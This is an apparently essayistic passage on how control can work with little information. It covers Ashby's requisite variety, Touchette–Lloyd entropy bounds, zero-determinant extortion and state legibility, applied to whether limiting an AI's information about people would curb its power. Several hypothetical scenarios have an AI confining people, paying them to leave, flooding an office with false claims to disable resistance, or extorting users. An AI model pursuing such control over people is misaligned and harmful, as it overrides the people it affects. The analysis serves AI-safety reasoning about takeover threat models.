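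Singapore combines control by error with control by cause when it sets charges for using busy roads at busy times. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) gives the best range of speeds on expressways as 45 to 65 km/h in its *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026*. According to LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026*, it lowered some charges for the school holidays because it expected less traffic, and raised others by a dollar because traffic had built up in April. The reductions depend on a simple model of what families do in June, while the increases require only a measurement of traffic, whatever its causes. In the Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates*, the acting minister is asked whether an increase should have waited because petrol had become more expensive. He replies that the charges are meant to manage congestion and that speeds had stayed too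 low.

An integral controller stops working once its action reaches a maximum, and San Francisco caps its parking rate by law, at $13 an hour from July 2025, rising by a dollar each year. Pricing may also fail to reduce congestion enough. LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* reports that traffic at one point on an expressway was still persistently slow, and that LTA might have to charge for more hours of the day.

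A controller can use the same method on one person. Imagine a landlord who wants a tenant to stop playing loud music at night and adds £10 to a weekly charge after every noisy week. If the music stops at £40, the landlord has succeeded without knowing what the tenant earns or why he likes music. But the landlord now has a small model of the tenant, because he has learned that £40 is enough and £30 is not. An AI in the landlord's position would learn this from the tenant's response, so removing psychology from its training data could not keep it from finding out.

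The landlord did need to know that a higher charge discourages noise, just as the heater's designer needed to know that heat warms a room. With people, even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. Kennaway observes that the effect of a higher hourly wage depends on what the worker wants. A worker who wants exactly £600 a week will work 40 hours at £15 an hour but only 30 at £20. An employer who wants 45 hours and keeps raising the wage will get less and less work. If he tried a lower wage, he could discover his mistake, and at £13.33 he would get his 45 hours. So a controller that is free to experiment can find the direction by trial, as long as the worker stays long enough.

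People can also interfere with the measurement. If someone holds a candle near a thermostat, it keeps reading 20°C while the room gets colder. Kennaway describes a similar case in the British National Health Service, where doctors had a target that no patient should wait more than four weeks for an appointment. They met it by not letting anyone book more than four weeks ahead, and patients waited just as long as before. A controller regulating only the recorded figure would have succeeded. To shorten the actual waits, it would have had to notice or foresee the trick, and a model of how doctors respond to targets would have helped with both.

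## Information limits on control, and actions that need no information

Raising a parking price until drivers respond takes very little information about them. Two results help show how much a controller can do with a given amount of information, or with none. W. Ross Ashby, who later co-wrote the good regulator paper, published the law of requisite variety in 1956, and Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related bound in 2000. Both results limit a controller that has to fit its action to the situation, but neither limits one that has an override action, which needs no information about the situation.

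### The law of requisite variety

*Variety* is Ashby's word for the number of distinguishable states something can be in, or of actions it can take. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) presents regulation as a game between two players, D and R, with a table of outcomes. D picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. R sees D's choice and picks a column, which stands for the regulator's response. R wins if the outcome where the row and column meet is the one R wants.

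The law applies to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so if R always makes the same move, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The three-position dial without its reset button has such a table.

Suppose such a table has nine rows and three columns. R can get any particular outcome at most once from each column, so at most three times in all. Since he has to respond to nine disturbances, he can't avoid having at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of moves. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the moves and the outcomes, all measured in bits, the law is

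$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

To hold the outcome to a single value, R therefore needs at least as many moves as there are disturbances. Ashby's example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out alike.

R also has to find out which disturbance he is facing, and one of Ashby's exercises shows how much information this can take. A general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing each division's manoeuvres takes a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million he would need to counter every manoeuvre.

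A real general might win anyway, because he doesn't need a separate response to every manoeuvre. If he blows up the only bridge, most of what the divisions might have done no longer matters.

### Tables with repeated outcomes

Ashby set other tables aside because they make R's game "too easy to be of interest", but they matter most for the argument about AI. Shortly before stating the premise, he gives a table in which one of R's moves wins against four of D's five possible moves. If D never plays the fifth, R can win by making the same move every time, without looking at what D has done.

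Ashby later extends the law to cover repeated outcomes. If an outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, the law becomes

$$V_O \ge V_D - \log_2 k - V_R.$$

An override action fills a column with one outcome, so $\log_2 k$ equals $V_D$. The right-hand side is then zero or less, and the law no longer limits R.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, makes a similar correction for buffering, which it defines as a constant reduction in variety that doesn't depend on any reaction by the regulator. For example, the thick walls of a house even out its temperature in any weather. The page therefore limits Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety" to *active* regulation.

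Many tables fall between these extremes. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains only whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C, so the butler only needs to know whether the guest is Mrs B. He could even bring both gin and sherry and let the guest choose, and then he would need no information about who had come, because the guest would supply it.

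Ashby stresses that his law does not depend on experiment. It concerns how outcomes can be arranged in a table, and only facts about the world can show which table describes a particular situation. This makes his one political example doubtful. He writes that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though he adds that this still has to be tested. The figure is plausible if a dictator needs a different response to everything each subject might do, but an order to close the border affects millions of people in the same way, whatever each was planning.

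### How much observation can add

The simple form of Ashby's law counts possibilities, so it gives a rare disturbance the same weight as a common one. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) use probabilities instead. They compare closed-loop control with open-loop control, which uses no observations.

Let $X$ be the state of the system before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards, and $C$ the controller's choice of action. The controller's success is the reduction in entropy, $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$. The bound is

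$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that a controller can achieve without observing anything, and $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit that the controller learns about the system can therefore improve on this best open-loop result by at most one bit.

Their first proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy can't change. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a second proof that is easier to follow:

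1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action, $c$. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop controller would do if it always took action $c$ and the system started in one of the states that lead to $c$.
2. The action therefore can't reduce the entropy on those occasions by more than $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$. Averaging over all the actions gives $H(X'|C) \ge H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}$, where $H(X|C)$ is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action.
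3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so $H(X') \ge H(X'|C)$.
4. Putting these together, $H(X) - H(X')$ is at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}} + H(X) - H(X|C)$. The last two terms are the mutual information, which completes the proof.

### Four ways to control a coin

Touchette and Lloyd's own example is a two-state system, like the fair coin that the regulator wanted to show heads. When she could only leave the coin as it was or flip it, she removed the full bit of entropy if she could see it and none if she was blindfolded.

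Now suppose she sees the coin through a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time. She turns the coin over whenever the sensor reads tails, so it ends up tails 11% of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.5 bits, and this reduction equals the information the sensor gave her.

Finally, suppose she has no sensor but can set the coin to heads directly. Doing so removes the whole bit without any observation, as does swapping the coin for a two-headed one.

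| What the controller can do | What she observes | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave or flip | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Leave or flip | A reading that is wrong 11% of the time | About 0.5 bits |
| Leave or flip | The coin itself | 1 bit |
| Leave, flip or set to heads | Nothing | 1 bit |

Touchette and Lloyd point this out. Leaving the state alone and flipping it both keep different starting states apart, so the controller needs information to bring them together. An action that merges the states needs no information. The bound still holds in the last row, but $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ has risen from zero to one bit, so observation can't reduce the entropy any further.

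Limiting a controller's information therefore limits what observation can add to its control, but not what it can achieve through actions that need no information. One contributor to an online forum has proposed limiting an AI's power by capping the information available to it. Another has observed that how well a system models the world is different from how much it can affect the world. The coin example supports the second point, because the controller in the last row has no information to cap.

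If she can set the coin to tails as well as to heads, she can also produce whichever face someone asks for without looking. Her actions then carry information about the request but none about the toss. She needs a separate override action for each outcome anyone might want, which soon becomes impractical for a system with many possible outcomes.

Touchette and Lloyd show that if an open-loop controller reduces a system's entropy by merging states, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. For a coin or a gate, the minimum increase is far too small to matter. A more practical disadvantage of override actions is that they aren't selective. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online guide to the 2004 theorem, compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs block sound without any information about it, which is enough for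 someone who only wants silence. The headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it, so they can let voices through while removing the rest.

### When a little information is worth a lot

The bound doesn't guarantee that an AI with only one bit of information about people can do at most one bit better than an AI with none. In the 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd make clear that $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the best open-loop result across all possible starting probabilities. The probabilities that give this result may be very different from the ones the controller actually faces.

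In a simple example, a dial has eight equally likely positions and two switches beside it. One switch sets the dial to zero and the other does nothing, and a hidden coin toss has decided which is which. The entropy of the whole system is four bits, three for the dial and one for the toss. A controller that picks a switch at random sets the dial to zero half the time, and someone who knew which switch it had picked would find that the entropy had fallen by 1.5 bits.

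A controller that learns the result of the toss always presses the working switch and removes all three bits of the dial's uncertainty. One bit of information therefore lets it remove 1.5 more bits than it could without that information. If the dial had 1,024 positions, the same bit would let it remove five more. The bound allows this because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ includes the case where the controller is certain to press the working switch.

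Small facts about people can be valuable in the same way. A thief who learns which of two clerks has the key to a building gains only one bit of information, but that bit may determine whether the thief gets in. A designer could therefore remove 99% of an AI's information about people and still leave the part most useful for controlling them.

Information can also fail to improve control. Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads nine times in ten, and the controller still has the sensor that errs 11% of the time. When the sensor reads tails, the coin is still slightly more likely to be heads, so she does best to ignore the sensor and leave the coin alone. If she turned the coin over whenever the sensor read tails, she would end up with tails 11% of the time instead of 10%.

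In some systems, a controller without information can't keep things as they are. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to a chaotic system, in which small differences grow with every step. If every available action doubles the gap between nearby states, an open-loop controller becomes one bit less certain of the state at each step. A controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop this uncertainty from growing. Limiting information would therefore strongly protect such a system from being controlled, as long as no override action was available.

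### The four kinds of control

A controller can often constrain or force people without information about them, just as someone can set a coin to heads without knowing which side is up. A locked shop door, for example, keeps everyone out. The controller needs information mainly when it wants to treat people differently. Picking out one resident of a city of a million takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Police need this information to arrest that person, but not to impose a curfew on the whole city.

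Withholding personal files from an AI would make it harder for the AI to single people out. But if it could confine everyone, it could still keep the person it was targeting off the streets. The missing information would then make its control cruder and worse for everyone else.

A controller that uses incentives can often make up for missing information by spending more. Suppose an AI wants 1,000 people to leave a valley, and the lowest payments they would accept are spread evenly between £0 and £100. If it knew each person's minimum, it could pay them about £50,000 in total. Without that information, it can offer everyone £100, and they will all leave for a total of £100,000. The AI relies on each person to judge whether the offer is enough. It still needs to know that hardly anyone will hold out for more than £100, which is a crude model of the population.

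A persuader usually needs information about the listener, much as someone who can only leave or flip a coin must see it to be sure it ends up heads. A speech that reassures one listener may alarm another, so the same action leads to different outcomes, as Ashby's premise requires. No known sentence gives every listener the same belief. A long conversation may also be a little like a chaotic system, since a small misunderstanding can grow until the speaker notices it. If so, a persuader has to keep learning about the listener, and an AI that couldn't do this would lose much of its influence.

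Even here, the bound covers only part of what a designer would want to withhold. It measures the value of observing the system's current state, not of knowing how people respond in general. If a sales pitch works on 70% of customers, an AI can use it on all of them without learning anything about any individual customer. The 70% figure comes from a model of the population, and the bound doesn't include the value of having that model.

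### Reducing other people's variety

Under Ashby's inequality, a controller can increase its own variety, $V_R$, by learning more responses, or reduce $V_D$, the variety of what it has to respond to. For example, customers might call a company with nine kinds of complaint when its automated system can give only three replies. The company can give callers a menu with three options instead of teaching the system six more replies. Callers can then say only three things to the system, though it doesn't understand them any better. States have often simplified the people they governed for similar reasons.

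An AI with poor models of people could do the same if it had enough power over their options. It would first have to impose the menu, and callers who disliked it might go to another company or turn up at the office. Reducing people's variety therefore tends to start with constraining them, and it works best where they can't leave.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) apply requisite variety to how people might lose control because of AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so their main concern is what people can still do, whether or not an AI is directing them. They distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will actually do. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that stops it from running at full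 power. They hold that a system's effective variety, rather than its intrinsic variety, must match the variety of the environment.

The paper adds that people can lose control without an AI gaining any, if AI reduces people's own variety. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant and lost access to it without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. An AI tutor for fractions can have this effect without modeling its pupils' fears or loyalties, so even a system like STEM AI could leave its users less able to manage without it.

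AI can also increase the variety that people have to deal with. Chin and colleagues cite courts facing AI-generated evidence and scientific journals facing AI-generated papers. Suppose an office can check 20 claims a day and receives 20 genuine ones. If an AI adds 180 false claims a day that look the same, and the office chooses which to check at random, it will check only about two genuine ones a day. The AI needs information about what a claim looks like, but none about the staff.

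Some of these effects aren't control in the sense used for the nine cases, because the AI hasn't chosen a range and kept people within it. A flood of false claims might disable the office without making it do anything in particular. But an AI seeking control could use the flood to stop the office from resisting, then bring about its chosen outcome by other means. Chin and colleagues also note that governments can restrict what their people are able to do, for instance by limiting free speech, and that AI could help them.

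They apply the law more loosely than Ashby does, counting heating power, speed, reach and money as variety, whereas he counts distinguishable states. A weak heater with a thousand settings has more variety in Ashby's sense than a powerful one that is either on or off, but only the powerful one will keep a house warm in a blizzard. The inequality therefore doesn't prove their broader claims, though many of them are reasonable without it. They also cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem to show that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of the environment, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Their own examples of flooding and lost skills suggest that an AI can considerably weaken people's control without such a model.

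## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

People can refuse an incentive, even when refusing leaves them worse off. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force terms on an opponent without representing anything about the opponent's mind.

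### The game and the strategy

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Press and Dyson use the conventional scores:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 each | 0 for her, 5 for him |
| She defects | 5 for her, 0 for him | 1 each |

Each player scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the same two people play many rounds, each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves.

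If she remembers only the last round, her whole strategy is four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. In Press and Dyson's example, she cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated last time, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only he did, and 0 if neither did.

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round, so call anything above 1 a player's surplus. If $s_X$ is her long-run average score and $s_Y$ is his, these four numbers guarantee that

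$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

Her surplus is three times his, however he plays. Press and Dyson call the 3 an *extortion factor*.

| His strategy | Her average score | His average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Toss a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

His best reply is to cooperate every time. She then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and defects in the other four. He averages 1.91 points a round, less than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation, and she averages more than 3. No other strategy would earn him more than 1.91.

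### Why the ratio holds

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof. Count her last move as a 1 if she cooperated and a 0 if she defected, and compare it with the probability that she cooperates next:

| Last round | Probability she cooperates next | Change | Her surplus minus three times his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
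| Only she cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change is the last column divided by 26. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because a probability can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so her average surplus is three times his. After 1,000 rounds, the expected average of that column is within 0.026 of zero.

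This argument doesn't depend on his strategy. She cooperates more when she is ahead of the target ratio and less when she is behind it, much as the integral controller adjusted the heat without a model of the room.

Press and Dyson derived the result differently. Suppose he also remembers one round and has four probabilities of his own. The two strategies together determine how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Press and Dyson show that the long-run average of any quantity that depends on the outcome is proportional to a determinant, a single number calculated here from four columns of four entries. One column depends only on her probabilities, one only on his, one on both, and the last lists the quantity's value for each outcome.

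A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. If she makes her column a multiple of "her surplus minus three times his", that quantity averages zero whatever he puts in his own column. Strategies of this kind are therefore known as *zero-determinant strategies*. In general, let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be her probabilities in the order of the table, and let $S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1)$ and $S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1)$ be the two players' scores. If

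$$(p_1 - 1,\; p_2 - 1,\; p_3,\; p_4) = \alpha S_X + \beta S_Y + \gamma,$$

then $\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0$. She can enforce any such relation for which her four probabilities come out between 0 and 1.

The extorted player gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the extortioner does. Press and Dyson prove that for any strategy he bases on a longer memory, there is another he could play, using only as much memory as hers, that would give the same scores. They also prove that he can't escape the extortion by changing his strategy from round to round.

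### Fixing the opponent's score

She can also set his average score, however he plays. If her probabilities are 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, he averages 2 points. If he always cooperates, she cooperates on average in two rounds out of three, and he gets 3 points in each of those and nothing in the rest. If he always defects, she cooperates on average in one round out of four, and he gets 5 points in that round and 1 in each of the others. With other probabilities she can hold his score at any value from 1 to 3.

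She can't do the same with her own score, which is 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a 2012 online discussion of the result, Press recalls that he came across these strategies when his program to search for stable strategies kept crashing. It crashed because it assumed that each player's strategy affects his own score. Sigmund and Nowak reply that they already knew how to fix an opponent's score, but didn't know about the much larger class of strategies that link the two scores.

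Fixing his score counts as control in the sense used for the nine cases, because she holds his outcome at a value she chose. It gives her no influence over his choices, because they all lead to the same score. Extortion gives him a reason to cooperate, but he still decides how large both surpluses are.

### Opponents who refuse

Press and Dyson expect extortion to work best on what they call an "evolutionary" player, who keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score and never considers his opponent's. They simulated ten such players, each against an extortioner using an extortion factor of 5. All ten ended up giving the extortioner the highest score she could get, 3.94, while they got 1.59. Press and Dyson haven't proved that this always happens.

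An opponent with a theory of mind can see that the extortioner might change her strategy. He can then defect, hurting them both, in the hope that she will settle for a smaller share. Press and Dyson point out that this turns the game into an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

His refusal can change her behaviour only if she notices it. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, he gains nothing by holding out. Her ignorance of his mind can therefore strengthen her position, because he can't bargain with someone who isn't paying attention. But it can also hurt her badly. If he stubbornly keeps defecting, she will average 1 point for as long as she is away, when she might have done much better by offering him a factor of 1.5.

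### Tests on people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 first-year students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told whether the opponent was a person or how long the game would last. The scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 paid 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

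Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were *generous*. They also enforced a linear relation, but relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff of 30 cents, so that when payoffs fell below 30 cents, the program lost more than the student.

The stronger extortion program averaged 19.2 cents a round, and its opponents about 12.8. Its surplus over 10 cents was therefore a little over three times theirs, close to what the theory predicts. But the program would have averaged 37.3 cents if the students had always cooperated, so it got only about a third of the possible surplus. The milder extortion program averaged 20.8 cents, and the generous programs did best, with 23.5 and 23.7.

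This was because students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

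A later experiment with 256 students found conditions in which people do give in to extortion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the stronger extortion program and the stronger generous one from 2014. They varied the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a fixed computer program. Among students who knew this and played 500 rounds, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortion program averaged 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous one, and reached 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing this cooperated less and less with the extortioner, and the generous program scored higher.

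Wang and colleagues think people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. The students may also have realised that nothing they did would change a fixed program, as in Press and Dyson's case of the player who has gone to lunch. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human opponent with a fixed strategy the same way.

When people play each other, some extort if they have a reason to care about winning. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. With no bonus, nine players used something like a generous strategy and none seemed to extort. When a player could earn an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead, some players extorted. Their partners often punished them by defecting, but they didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners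 earned less from the game itself than the generous players did, and extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, likewise found that people try to extort. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In other games, cooperation broke down.

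### When extortioners meet each other

If extortion succeeds, other players may copy it. But two players who each insist on three times the other's surplus can both get it only if both surpluses are zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players tend to copy whoever scores well. With the scores they used, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten players. In larger populations it could help displace defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replaced it.

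Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous strategies over extortionate ones. Their simulated populations of 100 players began with extortion and moved steadily towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

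These results count against extortion as a way for everyone to behave, but much less against a single extortioner who never meets another. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also modelled two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them, and mention rulers and subjects as another possible pair. When the microbes adapted faster than the hosts, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower-adapting side did better because the other side had to adjust to it.

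### What the extortioner has to know

The extortioner watches her opponent's last move, which gives her at most one bit of information about him per round. A player who always defects needs no information about her opponent and never scores less than he does. But his best reply is to defect as well, so both of them get 1 point per round. By watching her opponent's moves, the extortioner can make cooperating give him a higher score than defecting would.

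She also has to know the scores, which correspond to the table ψ in the 1970 theorem. Suppose mutual cooperation is really worth 4 points to him, but she uses the same four probabilities. Her surplus is then about 1.8 times his if he always cooperates and 2.3 times his if he decides by tossing a coin, so she no longer controls the ratio. In an experiment, the experimenter sets the scores as amounts of money, but elsewhere the value of a favour or an insult to someone depends on what he wants.

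Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, give a more exact version of this problem. In their model, players have private inclinations that their opponents can't see, and they incur a hidden penalty whenever they act against them, as when someone cooperates while wanting to defect or defects while wanting to cooperate. Liu and colleagues prove that no player can then enforce an exact linear relation between the scores. If the penalties for the two kinds of inconsistency differ enough, a player may still be able to enforce a limit, such as keeping her opponent's score below a certain value. She can therefore keep some control without knowing her opponent's inclinations, but that control is less precise.

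The proof of the ratio doesn't assume that the opponent wants a high score. That assumption matters only for whether the extortioner scores well. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, played the four programs from 2014 against five small language models. Some of the models that reason before answering identified defection as the higher-scoring move in any single round, so their games against extortion tended towards mutual defection and low scores for both sides. Llama, one of two models without this kind of reasoning, cooperated more with the extortioners than with the generous programs. The same four probabilities would score well against Llama and very poorly against an opponent that considers only the current round.

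The strategy's only model of the opponent is her memory of his last move, which changes with the evidence. The four probabilities never change, whatever he does. They encode the scores and the factor she has chosen, and contain nothing about what he believes or wants. The idea that he will give in because he prefers more points to fewer is a simple population model, but it belongs to whoever decided that extortion was worth trying, and the strategy would force the same ratio without it. Finding such strategies doesn't require psychology either, since Press's program found them while searching for something else.

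A better model of people would mainly help a designer choose the extortion factor. If she knew how much the German students cared about fairness, she could have predicted that a factor of 3 would earn less than generosity. But she could also have found the best program without knowing this, by trying all four and keeping the one that earned most.

Extortion also requires the opponent to stay in the game. According to *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players with the power to replace their partners earned 27.1 cents a round if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't, while the partners of extortioners earned only 16.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that firms might build extortion strategies into AI products to raise profits, and that people facing these strategies could avoid extortion only if they were able to leave.

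## States that ruled with simplified records of their people

An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has to recognise her opponent from one round to the next. Governments found it hard to recognise their own subjects for most of history. In fourteenth-century England, nine men in ten might share six first names, so a tax collector from outside the village couldn't tell which John had already paid.

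In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott calls a society *legible* if officials can identify, count and compare its people and property from standard written records, without a local guide. If controlling people requires a model of them, governments with crude records should have had little power, and people who stayed off the records should have escaped that power.

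### Names, measures and land

Officials largely invented permanent surnames. English clerks who needed a second name for a tax roll often made one up, and the person it referred to might never learn of it. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to list the wealth, age, home and land of everyone it ruled. A third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a fifth did in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Popular resistance and the cost of the work defeated the project, and officials went back to the old tax system.

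In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered Filipinos to take surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so in some towns every surname began with the same letter. He expected a full register of taxpayers to cost 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 more every year. But clerks rarely wrote down people's previous names, so officials could no longer trace who had owned land or owed tax before the change.

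Measures varied as much as names did. A *pinte* held 0.93 litres in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil, according to *Lee, Zhang*, Knowt's notes on a 2017 paper by the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang. A tax of 100 pintes would have taken 93 litres in Paris and 333 in Précy-sous-Thil.

Land was the hardest of the three to record. Scott describes an imaginary but realistic village in Southeast Asia where families exchange plots every seven years. The fruit on a tree belongs to whoever planted the tree, and fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. If a tree blows down, the owner keeps the trunk, the neighbours get the branches and a poor villager may take the leaves. Everyone in the village understands these rules, but no tax office could keep track of them, and the next village has different ones.

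Governments solved this by forcing villages to match their crude records. A *cadastral map* shows the boundaries of every plot and links it to one owner, who owes the tax on it. Where land had no single owner, the law created one. Under British rule in India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, and millions of others lost their customary rights to use the land. These changes reduced variety in Ashby's sense.

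People could also change themselves to fit a record, though not always as officials wished. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, which saved inspectors from going inside. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible. The government could recover the money by raising the rate per opening, but the dark, airless rooms did some harm to the health of the people living in them.

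### How little a tax collector needed

Some governments taxed people they couldn't identify. Russia's "soul tax" was nominally a tax on each person, but communities or their landlords paid it. If the full sum didn't arrive, officials usually punished the whole community. They needed to know where the village was and roughly how much it could pay, and the villagers, who knew one another, worked out who owed what.

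Scott concludes that a government's ignorance "may not be fatal" if it only wants some grain and a few conscripts. Better records let it take more. Knowt gives the example of Sweden, where royal bailiffs began listing peasant households in about 1540 and clergy later kept tax lists of their parishioners. Between 1690 and 1873, the country could keep about 1.5% of its population under arms, a higher share than several larger powers managed.

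Poor records also led states to do more harm for the same result. During the First World War, Russian officials had to requisition grain and draught animals without knowing what each farm could spare, so they ruined some farmers while others managed to hide their stores.

Scott puts most weight on standard records, which leave out local detail. Li, Liu and Ma (2026) find that local detail can also help rulers. They studied local gazetteers, the regional encyclopedias of imperial China, in 267 prefectures and found that these books helped the state extend its power locally between 960 and 1911. The effect came from detailed, concrete descriptions of what was distinctive about a place. A ruler with only standard records could evidently have done better with more local detail, even if those records were enough to collect a tax.

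### Villages in Tanzania

Between 1973 and 1976 the government of Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live near schools, clinics and clean water, and to grow more food, partly on shared fields. He had at first insisted that nobody should be forced to move, but when few people did, he made village life compulsory in December 1973.

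In an earlier trial in the Dodoma region, planners had spent one day on each village, and the national campaign left them even less time. Officials announced that only people who moved peacefully would get famine relief. Police and other officials burned houses or pulled them down. These methods required little knowledge of the people being moved, because destroying a family's house forced them out whatever they thought of communal farming. By Nyerere's count, the number of Tanzanians living in villages rose from 2 million to 13 million in a few years. Some of them hadn't moved, because officials in a few regions had only relabelled existing settlements.

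Farming in the new villages went badly. Officials liked sites along main roads because they were easy to reach and inspect, and about 60% of the villages were on semi-arid land that couldn't support permanent fields. Some families had to leave the flooded land their crops depended on, and others now lived too far from their fields to guard them against pests. Tanzania imported huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Scott blames the campaign, but it can't explain all of the imports because they began the year before most of the forced moves.

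Most of what the planners didn't know concerned soil, water and crops, so a better understanding of psychology wouldn't have told them where to put a village. They also misjudged how people would respond to the shared fields, which villagers neglected in favour of their own plots, despite a warning from the Ruvuma region. There, 15 villages had set up successful communal farms by themselves, and when officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it was a lot of work for no profit. The ruling party banned their association in 1968. Its leaders had enough information about what farmers wanted, so ignorance explains only part of the failure.

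The government controlled where people lived, but it couldn't make them productive. Scott thinks more time would not have fixed this, because each family's way of farming was finely adjusted to local conditions that no central office could have recorded. That may be too strong. A government that let farmers choose their own sites and crops could have used their knowledge without collecting it, though it would have given up much of its control.

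### Keeping out of reach

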